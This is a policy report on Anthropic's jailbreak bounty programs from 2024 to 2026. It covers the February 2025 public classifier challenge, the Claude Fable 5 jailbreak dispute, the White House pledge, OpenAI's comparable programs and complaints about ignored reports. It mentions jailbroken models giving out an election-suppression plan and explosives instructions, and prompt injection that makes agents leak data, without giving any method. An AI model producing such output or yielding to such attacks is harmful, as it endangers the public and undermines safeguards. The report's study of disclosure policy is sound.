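In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that it planned to expand the bounty "more broadly in the future". Over the next two years it opened a paid test of its jailbreak filters to the general public once, for a week, and then went back to invitations. It launched another program in July 2026, but its announcements did not make clear whether the program was open to everyone or offered payment.

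### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question related to chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

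Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One was the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who won a prize for a method Anthropic judged universal. Valen Tagliabue won the other prize for finishing first. Anthropic also paid the other two finishers, although it had not promised them anything, which brought the total to $55,000. It considered one of their methods borderline universal.

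Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 users tried the challenge, about 34 times as many as the 405 people Anthropic had invited in 2024.

The two tests differed in too many ways to show that the public found what the invited researchers had missed. The public attacked a later version of the filters and faced eight questions on one subject, while the invited group had faced ten across CBRN weapons.

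The week does weaken one argument for keeping the bounty closed. In 2024 Anthropic said it was making the bounty invite-only at first partly so that it could answer submissions promptly. During the week, an automatic grader let it handle thousands of entrants. The grader wrongly refused to assess about 1% of submissions, but most people got around this by running it again.

### The return to invitations

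In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. The target was again an unreleased system, this time an updated set of classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic started with researchers from the 2024 program and took applications from others with experience in red teaming or jailbreaks. It again said it required invitations so that it could give timely feedback, and it did not repeat its plan to expand more broadly.

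That round ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to another invite-only program, which tested the classifiers on its new Claude Opus 4 model and could also cover other safety systems. The announcement did not state a reward. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information related to biological threats. The announcement did not mention payment for those reports either.

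Access widened much more for ordinary security flaws than for jailbreaks. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid vulnerability disclosure program to new reports and directed researchers to its security bounty on HackerOne. That bounty pays for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and is open to everyone except people under sanctions or living in sanctioned countries. Under Anthropic's policy of the same date, jailbreaks are out of scope and are reported by email, with no reward offered.

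### Claude Fable 5 and the July 2026 program

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict cybersecurity filters, on 9 June 2026. The company reported that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic responded that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find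 the software flaws described in the Amazon report, and that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Even if Anthropic's bounty result is true, it may offer limited reassurance, because the dispute concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic regarded as narrow. The number of hours of testing is also a poor measure of how hard a system is to break, since a few experts may find in an afternoon what a larger group misses in weeks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic itself reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours.

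When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic launched a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model. This changed what outsiders could report on HackerOne, since the 2024 test had not covered cybersecurity and the target was now a public product. But in its announcements, Anthropic asked "security researchers" to submit findings "for our review" without mentioning an application, an invitation or a reward, so it is unclear from them whether the program is a bounty.

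Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such reports, which treats universality as a matter of degree. Severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that helps a model find a flaw every scanner already detects rates zero, even if the same jailbreak would have been serious when the flaw was unknown.

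The draft partly addresses Willison's objection that the earlier tests undervalued partial jailbreaks. A narrow method scores low for breadth, but Anthropic can raise the method's overall rating if its output is dangerous enough. But the draft does not link any rating to a payment.

### Whether Anthropic kept the White House pledge

Anthropic kept the pledge as worded. The pledge can be met with either a private bounty or a contest with prizes. Anthropic's older program was a private bounty, and its February 2025 challenge was a contest with prizes.

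The August 2024 program is limited evidence that Anthropic kept the pledge. The pledge concerns flaws that remain after a company's own red teaming, but participants attacked a prototype that Anthropic improved before adding such filters to its products. Their work looks more like the external red teaming that the companies promised separately, under a commitment to draw on "independent domain experts" for major releases.

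A reasonable reply is that the commitment refers to "weaknesses" in AI systems and does not require every part of those systems to be in public use already. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the filters, was already on the market. It is also better to learn that a safeguard fails before people depend on it.

Even so, the older program on released models fits the pledge better, because its participants could report problems that users might encounter. But Anthropic has disclosed too little about the program for outsiders to tell whether it led to many useful reports.

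The pledge's heading refers to encouraging "third-party discovery and reporting", and a private bounty gives no financial encouragement to people outside it, which strengthens the case against Anthropic. Anthropic has good reasons to vet people before asking them to extract weapons information, since a successful participant has both the information and a method for getting more. Those reasons apply less well to other kinds of harm.

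All the paid rounds with published terms since 2024 have concerned CBRN weapons. In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the news site Transformer had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 and obtained an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. A researcher who found the same problem would have had no obvious bounty to submit it to. The White House text mentions "unsafe behaviors" without limiting them to weapons.

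Legal protection also falls short of what Longpre and colleagues asked for in their 2024 safe-harbor proposal. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and does not mention account suspensions. Anthropic alone still decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

The new policy is somewhat less restrictive than the old one because its exclusions no longer include adversarial testing of models. Adding a sentence that extends the safe harbor to jailbreak research would remove the remaining doubt and cost Anthropic much less than a public bounty.

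### How independent researchers scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic full marks for this commitment in the most detailed outside assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

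Two of the criteria covered outside reporting: whether a company had established bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met both. The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Across all 30 criteria, Anthropic scored 80%, second to OpenAI's 83%.

This test was stricter than the pledge in one respect. The pledge lets companies choose between a new bounty and an extended one, so a company that did only one could have kept the pledge and still scored 50%, as Google did. Wang and colleagues also required specific evidence, and gave Salesforce no credit for its bug bounty because the company had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

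In other respects the test was lenient. OpenAI got full marks although its public bounty excluded jailbreaks, so a perfect score does not mean that a company pays for them. The criteria did not cover who could enter or how much participants earned. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Their result supports the view that Anthropic met the wording of the pledge, but does not show how well its programs served the pledge's purpose.

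They were less satisfied with the industry's treatment of outside researchers. They linked the low average to the safe-harbor proposal's finding that unclear company policies and fear of legal reprisal discourage reporting. They praised Anthropic's public page, which matches its actions to its commitments, as an example for other companies, but added that the page did not itself show that Anthropic had met their criteria.

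The score is also out of date, because it doesn't reflect the public challenge in February 2025, the later private rounds or the security bounty's new rules. The pledge has outlasted the Biden administration, which obtained it. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the rescission did not cover the voluntary commitments.

### OpenAI's similar division

OpenAI now has much the same arrangement as Anthropic. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some problems that would not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, attacks in which text planted by a stranger makes a user's AI agent leak private data or do something harmful. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time.

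OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, which is consistent with its 2023 objection that model-safety problems are hard to fix one at a time. The program is still broader than Anthropic's security bounty in one way, because its stated purpose includes the misuse of AI products as well as faults in code.

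OpenAI runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological risks. In July 2026, it made the bounty an ongoing program with rolling applications and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026), twice the highest sum Anthropic has publicly offered for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public may learn little about what they find.

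Anthropic's caution looks ordinary compared with OpenAI's. Both companies restrict their most sensitive tests to people they have approved, and neither offers the public a standing jailbreak reward with published terms. But OpenAI has been clearer about current pay, and its rolling applications make access more predictable for researchers than a one-week application window does.

### Complaints about unanswered reports

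Researchers outside a private bounty depend on the company reading its email, and at least two have complained that Anthropic did not respond properly.

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, sent Anthropic details of a jailbreak on 17 April 2026. According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, the company received a reply that day treating its message as an appeal against an account ban. Mindgard explained the mistake and asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team. It wrote again on 22 April to say it would publish, and did so on 5 May. The timeline lists no further reply.

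Mindgard benefits commercially from publicity about unsafe models, and it waited more than two months after finding the problem to report it. But it used the address on Anthropic's disclosure page, and by early May Anthropic's HackerOne policy gave a different address for jailbreaks. A misrouted message is understandable, but harder to excuse if nobody corrected the error after the sender pointed it out.

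The other complaint appeared in an IEEE Spectrum article. *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, summarized the article in December. A security researcher said that he had reported two jailbreaks affecting Claude and that Anthropic had marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market debut, he retried one, which he calls Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. He also said that Anthropic had not answered his emails. This is his own account, and the jailbreak could have worked months later either because Anthropic never fixed it or because a newer model brought the problem back.

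An earlier public record gives the complaint some support. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak of the same name, reported by David Kuzsmar. The center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had notified Anthropic on 6 March and had received no statement from it seven weeks later. Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X had not provided statements either, and of the companies listed, only DeepSeek had. The center considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which may explain why so few companies replied.

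In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to monitor "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock. It did not say whether those channels included the email addresses it gives to the public. CNAS has proposed that the US government set up its own process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing the jailbreaks and testing whether they affect other companies' models. Researchers could then report to the government when a company does not answer, although the minor jailbreaks that companies are most likely to ignore might also get little attention in a process designed around national security.
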